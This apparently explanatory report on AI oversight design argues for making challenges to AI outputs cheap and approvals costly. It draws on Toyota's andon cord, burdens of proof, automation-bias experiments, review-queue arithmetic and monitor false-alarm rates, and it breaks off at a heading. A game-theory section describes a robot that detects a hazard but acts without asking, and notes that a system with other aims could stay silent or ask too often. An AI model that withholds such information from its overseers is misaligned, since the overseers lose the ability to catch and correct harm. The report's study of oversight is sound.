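# Asymmetric friction in AI oversight: cheap challenges and costly endorsements

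## What it means to make doubt cheap and trust expensive

Asymmetric friction is a rule for designing AI oversight so that anyone can easily question an AI output, but approving one for others to rely on takes real work or evidence. The rule is based on a common observation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes in *Levels of Friction*, that people do vastly more of something when it is easy and vastly less when there is even a small barrier. In most software that offers AI suggestions, accepting them is the easiest option. The idea of making challenges easier than approvals is older than AI, and a well-known working example comes from car manufacturing.

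### The andon cord

Workers on a Toyota assembly line have a cord or a button within reach. Toyota's *production system* page explains that an operator who notices a defect or a delay can pull the cord, which lights up the andon, a board that displays problems. According to a company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the pull lights a numbered lamp and a supervisor hurries to that station. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at the end of one complete job, and stops there only if the supervisor and the worker haven't dealt with the trouble by then. A reader of Toyota UK's *Andon* asked the company whether pulling the cord stops the line or calls for help. The company replied that it does both, since the pull calls the team leader and the line stops if time runs out.

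This arrangement illustrates most of the basic terms. Pulling the cord is a *challenge*, an act that questions an output and asks for someone to check it. In AI oversight, a challenge could be a reviewer's objection, a user's bug report or a second model's critique. An *endorsement* is any act that lets people rely on an output, such as an approval, a signature or acceptance for publication. The line worker endorses the car by letting it roll on. *Friction* is the time, effort, money, evidence or personal risk that an act requires from the person who does it. The *adjudicator* is the person, panel or model that decides whether a challenge is right, here the team leader. The *default rule* determines what happens to the challenged output until the adjudicator decides. Toyota's rule is a compromise in which the car keeps moving for the rest of the job cycle and then waits.

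Physical effort is the least of what discourages a worker from pulling the cord. As Lean Blog points out, a pull also lights a lamp with the station's number on it, brings a supervisor over, and attaches the worker's name to whatever happens next. A worker who keeps quiet faces no consequences that day, because the defect turns up later as somebody else's problem. The difficulty of raising a challenge therefore depends heavily on how the supervisor reacts, especially when the alarm was false. In *The triumph of lean production*, a 2007 BBC article, Steve Schifferes reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust at Ford. The comparison is loose because the plants built different vehicles, and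 the number of pulls doesn't measure defects caught, but the figures do suggest that installing a cord is a minor part of making challenges easy to raise.

A challenge also needs someone to answer it. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) describes a visit to a plant in Toyota City with roughly one team leader for every eight workers. The visitors saw workers call for help often and get it within seconds, and the line stopped only once. Toyota expects workers to pull the cord when they merely suspect a problem, so the *precision of challenges*, the share that turn out to be right, does not have to be high. This works because Toyota employs people to respond and because most pulls end without halting anything.

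### Older versions of the tilt

The cord makes it easy to raise a doubt, but it doesn't make approval any harder, because a worker who sees nothing wrong lets the car pass without doing anything. Courts and drug regulators are better models for making approval harder.

In a criminal trial under the common law, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence only has to raise such a doubt. A conviction endorses the accusation, so the law makes it harder to reach than an acquittal. If the jury remains unsure, it must acquit. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defended this arrangement by saying it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He therefore judged one wrongful conviction to be worse than ten wrongful acquittals.

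Drug regulation works in a similar way. Before a regulator endorses a drug for sale, the manufacturer has to run clinical trials and submit the results, a process that takes years and a great deal of money. Once the drug is on sale, a doctor who suspects a side effect can challenge it by filling in a form, without proving that the drug was the cause. The default before approval is that nobody sells the drug, so patients who would benefit from a sound drug have to wait for it.

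### Two errors, and which way software leans

Both examples depend on the distinction between a *false acceptance*, which endorses an output that is wrong or harmful, and a *false rejection*, which blocks or discards a sound one. Any real review process produces some of both, and changing the friction on challenges or endorsements tends to reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of making objections take more effort. In the study, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand so that they could control which were wrong. One group only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other also had to supply the right value. The second group objected less. They let more wrong figures through, as the friction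 argument predicts, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the first group, and the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for participants' characteristics and how long they took.

This result counts against the assumption that making it easier to object improves review. Perhaps having to find the correct value made people look again before they objected, which would have screened out some bad challenges along with the good ones. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the effort required to object shifts errors from one type to the other. Whether that shift is welcome depends on how much worse one type of error is than the other, and a count of correct answers treats them as equal.

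Ordinary software usually makes accepting easier than refusing, which is the wrong way round for catching false acceptances. Cookie banners are a familiar example. Computer Weekly reported that the French data protection regulator, CNIL, was fining Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites let visitors accept all cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of manipulative design on shopping websites, classes a design as "asymmetric" when it puts unequal burdens on the choices it offers.

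AI tools can also make accepting easier than objecting, even when nobody intends to manipulate the user. A user can accept a drafted paragraph or block of code with a single keystroke. To object, the user has to notice that something is off, work out what, and often write the replacement. Making the two buttons the same size would not remove this difference, because most of the friction is in the thinking. Such quick acceptance is weak evidence of quality. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but eventually kept only 52% of them. Developers revise code for many reasons, so the other 48% were not all errors, but the initial acceptance was clearly not a considered endorsement.

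### Automation bias and confirmation bias

This asymmetry matters more because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. The bias leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

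Wrong AI advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these results show how people respond to supposed machine advice and do not predict what happens in a clinic.

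People also distrust AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them advice, and let them change their answers. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice 9% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, while both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. The 45% rejection rate is probably inflated, so under-reliance may not outweigh over-reliance by as much as these figures suggest. The researchers counted respondents as following advice only if they switched to it, and the tally seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. Its number of rounds (1,592 for the public) is close to what 702 people would produce over five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them. The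 9% also understates how often the public followed wrong advice when they received it, because its base includes rounds where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model puts the chance of following it at about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

*Confirmation bias* is the older and more general habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs. With AI advice the two can combine. A second opinion that agrees feels like a check even when it repeats the same error. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, cites work by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's recommendation happened to match a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect they call "false confirmation".

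The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias in connection with human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that mention. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) notes that Article 14 of the Act also gives the overseer a "stop button". Like the andon cord, the button makes it easier to halt the system but no harder to wave an output through.

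### Friction in general, and explanations

Designers have argued for some years that making everything effortless is a mistake. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) collects examples of helpful friction, such as cooling-off periods for buyers and prompts that interrupt automatic behavior. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, define friction for AI tools as intentional constraints that slow or challenge an interaction to promote deliberation. They warn that too much friction frustrates people or leads them to click through it by habit.

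Friction of this kind is often symmetric, meaning that it slows every act equally. If approving an AI output takes two seconds and objecting takes three minutes, a compulsory 30-second pause before either button works means that approving takes 32 seconds and objecting takes three and a half minutes. The pause may give the reviewer useful time to think, but objecting still takes 178 seconds longer than approving. Asymmetric friction changes that gap, and enough of it can make approving take longer than objecting. *Redesigning Trust* (2026), which proposes a test for fair design in financial apps, uses the same distinction to detect unfair design. Its test catches a provider that makes leaving a service harder than joining it, but does not by itself catch one that makes both equally tedious.

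A third variant adds friction to only some outputs. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) models a system that shows a yellow flag whenever the AI's prediction is uncertain. This directs attention to the doubtful cases, provided the flagged predictions are more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't change how much effort approving takes relative to objecting.

Explanations inform the reviewer but require nothing of them, so a reviewer can click approve without reading the AI's reasons. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. It also credits cognitive forcing functions, such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer, with reducing over-reliance. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues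 that a coherent rationale satisfies the reader's wish for an answer, so they stop checking. It is a perspective piece and offers this mechanism as theory.

The effect can reverse when the reviewer is a language model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some overseers to confidently reject correct work, but did not make overseers miss errors. An explanation can apparently push a reviewer toward approval or rejection, so it is a poor substitute for a rule about what approval requires.

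"Asymmetric friction" is not an established term, and La Rosa and Beretta caution that even "friction" may not be the standard word for what they describe. The evidence comes from several fields that seldom cite one another, including factory management, human factors research, interface design, software security, scientific publishing and experiments in which AI systems argue before a judge. Researchers in each field have measured part of the arrangement, usually for their own purposes, and a result about cookie banners or cockpits may not carry over to reviewing AI outputs.

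### A team with outputs to release

An invented example makes the mechanisms easier to compare. A software company uses an AI system to write 100 changes a day to a program that handles payments. Five of them contain a fault that would harm customers, and nobody knows in advance which five. Three reviewers decide which changes to release.

At present, each change arrives with a summary and a green button that releases it in one click. To object, a reviewer must open a form, describe the fault and propose a fix, and the change still goes out on schedule unless someone rules on the objection first. By late afternoon, approval fatigue has set in and reviewers click the green button most of the time.

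Under asymmetric friction, anyone who sees the change, including a support worker or a customer in the test group, could hold it with one click and a sentence of explanation. A reviewer who wanted to release it would first have to record a test they ran and what it showed. A held change would stay on hold until a senior engineer, acting as adjudicator, made a decision. That engineer has perhaps two hours a day for this, enough to settle twelve disputes at ten minutes each.

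## When the asymmetry pays: error costs, base rates and review capacity

The payments company has to decide 100 times a day whether a change is safe enough to release. How cautious it should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, how often the AI is wrong, and how many disputes its engineer can settle.

### The release threshold

Suppose a wrong output costs L if people rely on it, and a good output costs B, its forgone benefit, if the reviewer withholds it. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the chance that an output is wrong, releasing it has an expected cost of p × L and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

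p × L < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the release threshold. When L equals B, it is one half, and the reviewer should release anything more likely right than wrong. If a faulty payment change costs 19 times as much as a good one withheld, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Since 5% of the company's changes are faulty, the company would be indifferent between releasing and withholding an unexamined change. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the threshold drops to 1%, and the company should withhold every unexamined change.

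Costly endorsement is useful here because the reviewer now needs evidence that lowers p from 5% to below 1%. A test that passes every sound change and one in ten faulty ones would be enough, since a change that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being faulty. If L equals B, the change clears the threshold without any test. The company should then require the test only if testing 100 changes costs less than the damage from the 4.5 faulty releases it would prevent.

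The tilt towards caution therefore follows from L being larger than B, and it reverses when L is smaller. For an AI system that issues fire warnings, B is far larger than L, because a false warning causes a needless evacuation while suppressing a true one may lead to deaths. If B is 99 times L, a warning should be suppressed only when the chance that it is false exceeds 99%, so the alarm should sound for nearly every warning, including many that are probably wrong. Requiring an officer to collect evidence before the alarm goes off would add friction to the wrong decision.

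High stakes alone don't justify making it easier to challenge than to endorse. If both kinds of error become ten times as harmful, the ratio of their harms stays the same, and so does the threshold.

### Burdens of proof

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes the same observation about criminal trials, where lawyers often cite high stakes as the reason for demanding strong proof. Under the formula, Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio means a jury should convict only if the chance of innocence is below 1/11, or about 9%. Kaplow doubts that any fixed ratio makes sense. He points out that nobody would tell doctors it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy one, whatever the disease or operation. Doctors weigh how much treatment would help a sick patient, how much it would harm a healthy one, and how likely the patient is to be sick.

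Reviewing AI outputs most resembles the part of Kaplow's analysis that covers permission for future conduct, such as licences and merger approvals. A tribunal sees some evidence that an act would be harmful and decides whether to prohibit it. If it starts to prohibit on slightly weaker evidence, it blocks more harmful acts, and society gains the harm avoided minus the benefit those acts would have brought. It also blocks more benign acts, and society loses their benefit. The best standard is the one at which these gains and losses balance. This is the same rule as the release threshold, with L equal to the harm minus the act's benefit. The required probability could lie anywhere, depending on the size of these gains and losses, and Kaplow notes that an examiner should want more assurance before licensing someone to carry hazardous cargo than before issuing an ordinary driving licence. A "more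 likely than not" standard ignores how much is lost from each kind of error, so it is right only when the two losses happen to be equal.

In drug approval, the best tolerance for error varies widely even within one institution. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimated the costs of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one for 25 of the most lethal diseases. The usual standard for a trial allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, they put the best figure between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than current practice. These percentages give the chance that an ineffective drug passes. Release thresholds concern the chance that something that passes is bad, but they depend on the same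 two costs. A company that uses one approval procedure for everything its AI produces is probably too strict with some outputs and too lax with others.

The formula also treats the supply of outputs as fixed, and people adjust to rules. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, models people who decide whether to act after considering how likely a tribunal is to punish them. Weaker proof requirements deter some harmful acts and also "chill" some benign ones, because innocent people fear a mistaken penalty. At the best standard, a further small relaxation would bring equal amounts of two things:

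- the harmful acts it would deter, multiplied by the harm each would do minus its private benefit
- the benign acts it would chill, multiplied by the benefit each would bring

The number of people close to changing their minds matters here, and a count of past errors does not measure it. He therefore considers fixed costs per error, like L and B, an unsatisfactory shortcut. At the payments company, a demanding approval step might lead engineers to submit better changes, or to stop submitting small, useful ones. Either response would alter the 5% error rate that the company used to set the rule.

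### Precision and the base rate

A challenge tells the adjudicator something only if people challenge wrong outputs more often than good ones. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that someone challenges, and f the share of good outputs that someone challenges. The precision of challenges is then

e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f).

With e at 5%, d at 80% and f at 5%, precision is about 46%, so slightly fewer than half of the challenges are right. If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and its reviewers behave exactly as before, precision falls to 14%, because there are fewer errors to find and about as many correct outputs to challenge by mistake.

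*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this arithmetic to software agents, most of whose actions are harmless, and warns that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. The guide therefore treats the size of the review queue as part of the monitor's setting. It also cites a 2025 result in which, at a 1% false-alarm rate, sending selected actions to human reviewers caught about 15% more bad actions than spreading the same oversight over all actions.

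Whether an oversight method is worth using can depend on the base rate of errors. In the *Beyond Accuracy* experiment with AI overseers on compliance tasks, half of the recommendations were wrong. Showing the overseers a detailed account of how the work had been done, rather than no account, cut their rate of missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised their rate of false alarms from 39% to 60%. (These figures come from the version in which the evidence had no label showing which option it described.) Per 1,000 items, that is 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the account is worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. At the payments company's error rate of 5%, the same overseers would avoid 0.7 misses per 1,000 items and raise about 200 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least 285 times as harmful.

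### A thousand outputs and a hundred checks

The payments company's AI writes 1,000 changes in ten working days, and 50 of them are faulty. The senior engineer could settle 120 disputes in that time, but some take longer than others, so we assume 100. We also assume that the engineer always rules correctly.

Anyone who wants to hold a change must click a button and write a sentence about what looks wrong. At this level of effort, people challenge 80% of the faulty changes and 5% of the good ones. That makes 40 true challenges and about 48 false ones. The engineer reviews all 88, stops the 40 faulty changes and releases the rest. Ten other faulty changes go out because nobody challenged them.

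The company then drops the required sentence, so people can challenge a change with just a click. They now challenge 90% of the faulty changes and 30% of the good ones, which gives 45 true challenges and 285 false ones. Precision falls from 46% to 14%. The engineer still has time to review only 100 of the 330 challenged changes, and a random 100 would include about 14 faulty ones. The remaining 230 include about 31 faulty ones. If the company by default releases challenged changes that the engineer hasn't reviewed, those 31 go out along with the 5 that nobody challenged, for a total of about 36 faulty changes. If it holds them by default, only the 5 go out, but about 199 good changes are held up.

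| Arrangement | Faulty changes released | Good changes stuck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release everything, no review | 50 | 0 |
| Click and a sentence, engineer checks all 88 challenges | 10 | 0 |
| Click only, engineer checks 100 of 330, company releases the rest | 36 | 0 |
| Click only, engineer checks 100 of 330, company holds the rest | 5 | 199 |
| Click only, enough engineers to check all 330 | 5 | 0 |

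When unchecked changes are released by default, making challenges easier more than triples the number of errors released. People spot more faults than before, but most of those faults are still waiting for review among false alarms when time runs out. Roughly the same thing happened to the maintainers of curl, an open-source file-transfer program, when they received large numbers of AI-written bug reports.

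The same threshold applies to deciding whether to hold or release the unchecked changes. About 14% of them are faulty, so holding is right if B/(B + L) is below 14%, meaning that a faulty release does more than about 6.3 times as much harm as a stuck good change. With the sentence required, 46% of challenged changes are faulty, and holding them is right if L exceeds about 1.2 times B. Holding by default is therefore much easier to defend when challenges are fairly precise.

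Even where it is right to hold challenged changes, allowing so many challenges may do more harm than good. Compared with requiring a click and a sentence, requiring only a click and holding unchecked changes prevents 5 more errors but blocks 199 good changes, so L would have to be about 40 times B to justify it. This calculation assumes that a blocked change is lost. If the engineer catches up within a week, the loss from the delay is less than B, but in this example another 230 challenges go unchecked every ten days, so the backlog keeps growing.

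Kaplow remarks that the default does not matter in his model of permissions. That is true when a tribunal decides every case at once and at no cost. When the tribunal has more cases than it has time to decide, the default matters because it determines the outcome of every case left undecided.

Filing effort, checking capacity and the default rule thus have to be set together. For a given number of outputs N and a capacity of C checks, the adjudicator keeps up only if

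N × [e·d + (1 − e)·f] ≤ C.

At the company, each additional percentage point of f adds 9.5 challenges to the queue, while each additional point of d adds only half a challenge. Nearly all the pressure on the engineer comes from challenges to good changes. The company could lower f by requiring a sentence of explanation, a deposit or a filing fee with each challenge, as long as d does not fall much too. It could also have the engineer review the most convincing challenges first, which would catch more faults than the 14 caught by picking at random.

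Hiring more engineers would solve the problem only for a while. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies institutions such as patent offices, where the total review time needed (the load) must stay within the reviewers' available hours. He shows that if the load grows at a compound rate and capacity grows only linearly, the load always overtakes capacity. At 30% growth a year, doubling the initial capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years if there is no further hiring. The payments company, with 88 challenges and capacity for 100, would reach its limit in about six months if its challenges grew that fast. Naito's model is theoretical, and he has not fitted it to data. It also concerns places where anyone may submit, whereas a company that controls how much its AI writes can have it write less.

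Overload is also hard for an institution to notice. Institutions respond to the errors they detect, as Naito notes, and they detect fewer when reviewers are overloaded. In the example, the engineer confirms 40 faults under the slower filing rule and only 14 under the click-only rule. A manager who tracked only confirmed faults might conclude from the lower count that the AI had improved.

### When the human declines to look

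So far the challenges have come from people, who know less about an output than the system that produced it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) studies what happens when the AI can challenge its own proposal. A contextual bandit is a model in which each round presents a new situation, unaffected by earlier actions. Tong's version takes its moves from *The Oversight Game* (2025). The AI either plays, meaning it carries out its plan, or asks, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The human can stop the plan only if the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee, so in this report's terms the default rule is release. If the AI plays, nobody can intervene, an assumption meant for settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

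Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. If the shelf is sound, the grab is worth 430 on average. If a bracket is giving way, the grab is worth −840, because the stack will probably topple. The robot can tell from its sensors which case it is in. The operator knows only that the chance of a hazard is 30%, so the expected value she calculates is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Because this is positive, she trusts the robot.

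Her reasoning is correct given what she knows. She would intervene only if the chance of a hazard exceeded 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%, which is the release threshold with B at 430 and L at 840. But suppose the robot has detected a failing bracket. It can predict that she would trust it even if it asked, so asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing else. The robot therefore goes ahead, and the stack comes down.

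The robot doesn't know the operator's priorities either. It assigns a 50% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grab and a 50% chance that she would accept the outcome. If the two could agree on a policy in advance, the robot should ask about a hazard whenever the chance that she would object is above 100/840, or about 12%. The policy would gain 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per grab on average. Tong uses the term "slab" of avoidable harm for the set of cases where the policy would help but the operator's trust prevents it. Here the slab covers every case where the operator's estimate of the hazard is 34% or less and the robot's estimate that she would object is above 12%.

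Making the robot's asks credible removes this region. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, an ask raises the operator's estimate of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grab. Some asks can be false alarms, since she should intervene whenever the precision of the robot's challenges, meaning the share that are warranted, exceeds the release threshold of 34%. Reducing the penalty for asking does not remove the region, because a robot that expects to be ignored will not ask if there is any penalty. If the robot asked before every grab, the operator's estimate would stay at 30% and she would be right to let the grab proceed.

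The operator can learn over repeated rounds. In the example, an unsafe grab topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time and a safe one never does, so she will usually know after the first accident. The robot can also ask about a hazard even though she will ignore the question this time, in order to change her mind for the next round. Tong shows that always asking about hazards beats never asking if the chance that she would object exceeds the 12% figure divided by the weight given to the next round, or about 13% with a weight of 0.9. Either way, the first hazardous grab still happens, and how best to combine the two approaches is an open problem.

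The model gives the robot and the operator the same payoff, so the robot never has a reason to hide a failing bracket. That assumption excludes much of what people worry about in AI oversight, because a system with other aims could stay silent, or ask so often that its questions no longer signaled a problem. But even with a fully cooperative AI, making challenges easy to raise achieves nothing if the person receiving them has already decided to trust the AI.

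### The case for calibration without a tilt

Many researchers who study how people use AI advice would not favor either challenges or endorsements. Their aim is calibrated or "appropriate" reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. On this view, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are both failures. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which proposes appropriate reliance as a goal for AI oversight specifically, notes that some aids reduce one failure but increase the other. For instance, showing people contrasting explanations made them rely less on both wrong and right advice.

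The argument for asymmetric friction is strongest when it separates how much people rely on AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the loss in human-AI decisions into "reliance loss", from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and "discrimination loss", from following it on the wrong cases. It measures these losses using two benchmarks, an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and one who follows the AI as often as the participants did but picks the best cases for it. In an experiment with law school admission questions, participants did over-rely on the AI, as the original researchers had said. But most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so a general tilt against accepting, which corrects only the over-reliance, would have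 gained very little.

Explanations don't seem to give reviewers the missing ability to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, according to research summarised in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). The paper also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a uniform tilt directly. They paid 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice, in three groups of 60:

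- The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer.
- The uniform-bonus group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer.
- The targeted-bonus group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving it themselves, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

The uniform bonus cut the share of images on which people simply accepted the AI's answer from 50.5% to 13%, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. The targeted bonus cut acceptance to 19.9%, and accuracy was 65.3%. Under the uniform bonus, people chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer on 45% of images, compared with 17% at baseline. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they did it for the money.

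The accuracy differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60. The paper reports p-values below 0.001, but its test statistics are roughly ten times what the group sizes imply, apparently because the analysis counted its weighting scheme as extra data. The collapse in reliance, however, is far too large to be chance. A uniform tilt greatly changed behaviour without visibly improving accuracy, as advocates of calibration would predict.

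Under-reliance can also be the more common mistake. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. On questions where the team answered first and then saw the AIs' suggestions, players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. Either mistake lost the team the same ten points per question part, so L equalled B and there was no reason to favour accepting or rejecting suggestions. Adding friction to acceptance would have made the under-reliance worse.

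Someone who favours calibration can still accept the release threshold. A calibrated reviewer estimates p without bias and then compares it with B/(B + L), so the difference in harm between the two errors is counted once, openly, when the decision is made. Guo and colleagues define appropriate reliance by expected payoff, which allows one error to be worse than the other. Someone who favours calibration would object to adding the tilt again through friction. If a reviewer already demands less than a 5% chance of error because faulty payments are expensive, and the approval form is also made tedious to discourage approvals, the company adjusts for the same risk twice. Some of friction's successes may also come simply from making people stop and think. Jessica Hullman, one of Guo's co-authors, suggested in a 2022 blog post that this effect should serve as a baseline, to show how much of any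 improvement comes from attention alone.

This argument assumes that reviewers start from a neutral position. Holstein and colleagues give a reason to doubt that, because checking takes effort that accepting doesn't. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer unless its chance of being right falls below their own by more than a certain margin. That margin is the effort divided by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, the effort counts as 1, and the reward and penalty add up to 10. The margin is then 10 percentage points, so the person accepts any answer with at least an 80% chance of being right and follows the AI even though it is the worse judge. Some friction on accepting, or a reward for checking, is needed just to restore neutrality.

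Calibration also requires a usable estimate of p for the output in question. Gor and colleagues found that when players and AI disagreed, choosing whichever answer the stated confidence favoured did little better than chance. Reviewers most need the estimate in these disputed cases. Where confidence scores are reliable, the company should direct its engineer's time to the doubtful changes and let the others through with little review. Where the scores are unreliable, the company may still know that about 5% of changes are faulty and that releasing a faulty one does perhaps 50 times as much harm as withholding a good one. Those two figures are enough to justify requiring evidence before release, even though they do not show which changes are faulty.

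## Approval steps that require work or evidence

The payments company has good reason to require more than a click before each release. It could ask more of the reviewer, such as forming an opinion before seeing the AI's summary, waiting before approving, writing down a reason or getting a colleague to sign as well. Or it could require whoever wants the change released to provide evidence.

Steps like these can easily waste time without catching anything. Suppose a step passes a share g of good outputs and a share b of bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

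odds that a passed output is wrong = odds beforehand × b / g.

If 5% of the company's changes are faulty, the odds that a change is faulty are 1 to 19 before review. If reviewers have to retype the title of every change before approving it, good and bad changes pass equally often, so the odds for an approved change are still 1 to 19, no matter how much effort the typing takes. A step that passes 95% of good changes and 30% of bad ones lowers those odds to about 1 to 60. On this account, friction on approval is useful only when the effort produces information about the output.

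### Thinking before seeing the answer

Hospitals try to prevent misdiagnosis with checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements that a doctor rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. These are *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt quick, intuitive judgment at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether they also work on people who receive advice from an AI.

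Participants, recruited through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, and on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the key ingredient and gave wrong advice. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. There were three forcing designs:

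- People answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all.

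| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient, AI wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut overreliance by a quarter and recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. People with no AI still did much better.

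Accuracy over all questions barely changed. Since the AI was right on three quarters of them, the figures imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop is small enough to be noise, but if it is real, forcing people to think made them reject some good advice along with the bad. If people reviewed the payments company's changes in the same way, forcing would correct about 10 mistakes on the 50 faulty changes in every 1,000 and add about 47 on the 950 good ones. It would therefore be worthwhile only if a mistake on a faulty change were at least five times as harmful as one on a good change. If releasing a faulty change does fifty times as much harm as withholding a good one, forcing is well worthwhile for the company, though it might not be for a company with milder faults.

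Participants in the experiment were nearly as willing to use the forcing designs as the ordinary ones, although the study is also known for showing that people dislike being forced to think. On a five-point scale of willingness to use the system frequently, the forcing designs scored 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be chance. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who thinks that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate such friction while consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort.

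Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefits also depended on "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant gain. On the easier half of the task, finding the right ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 percentage points). Forcing steps may therefore help reviewers who enjoy effortful thinking the most, particularly on hard cases.

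### Later forcing experiments

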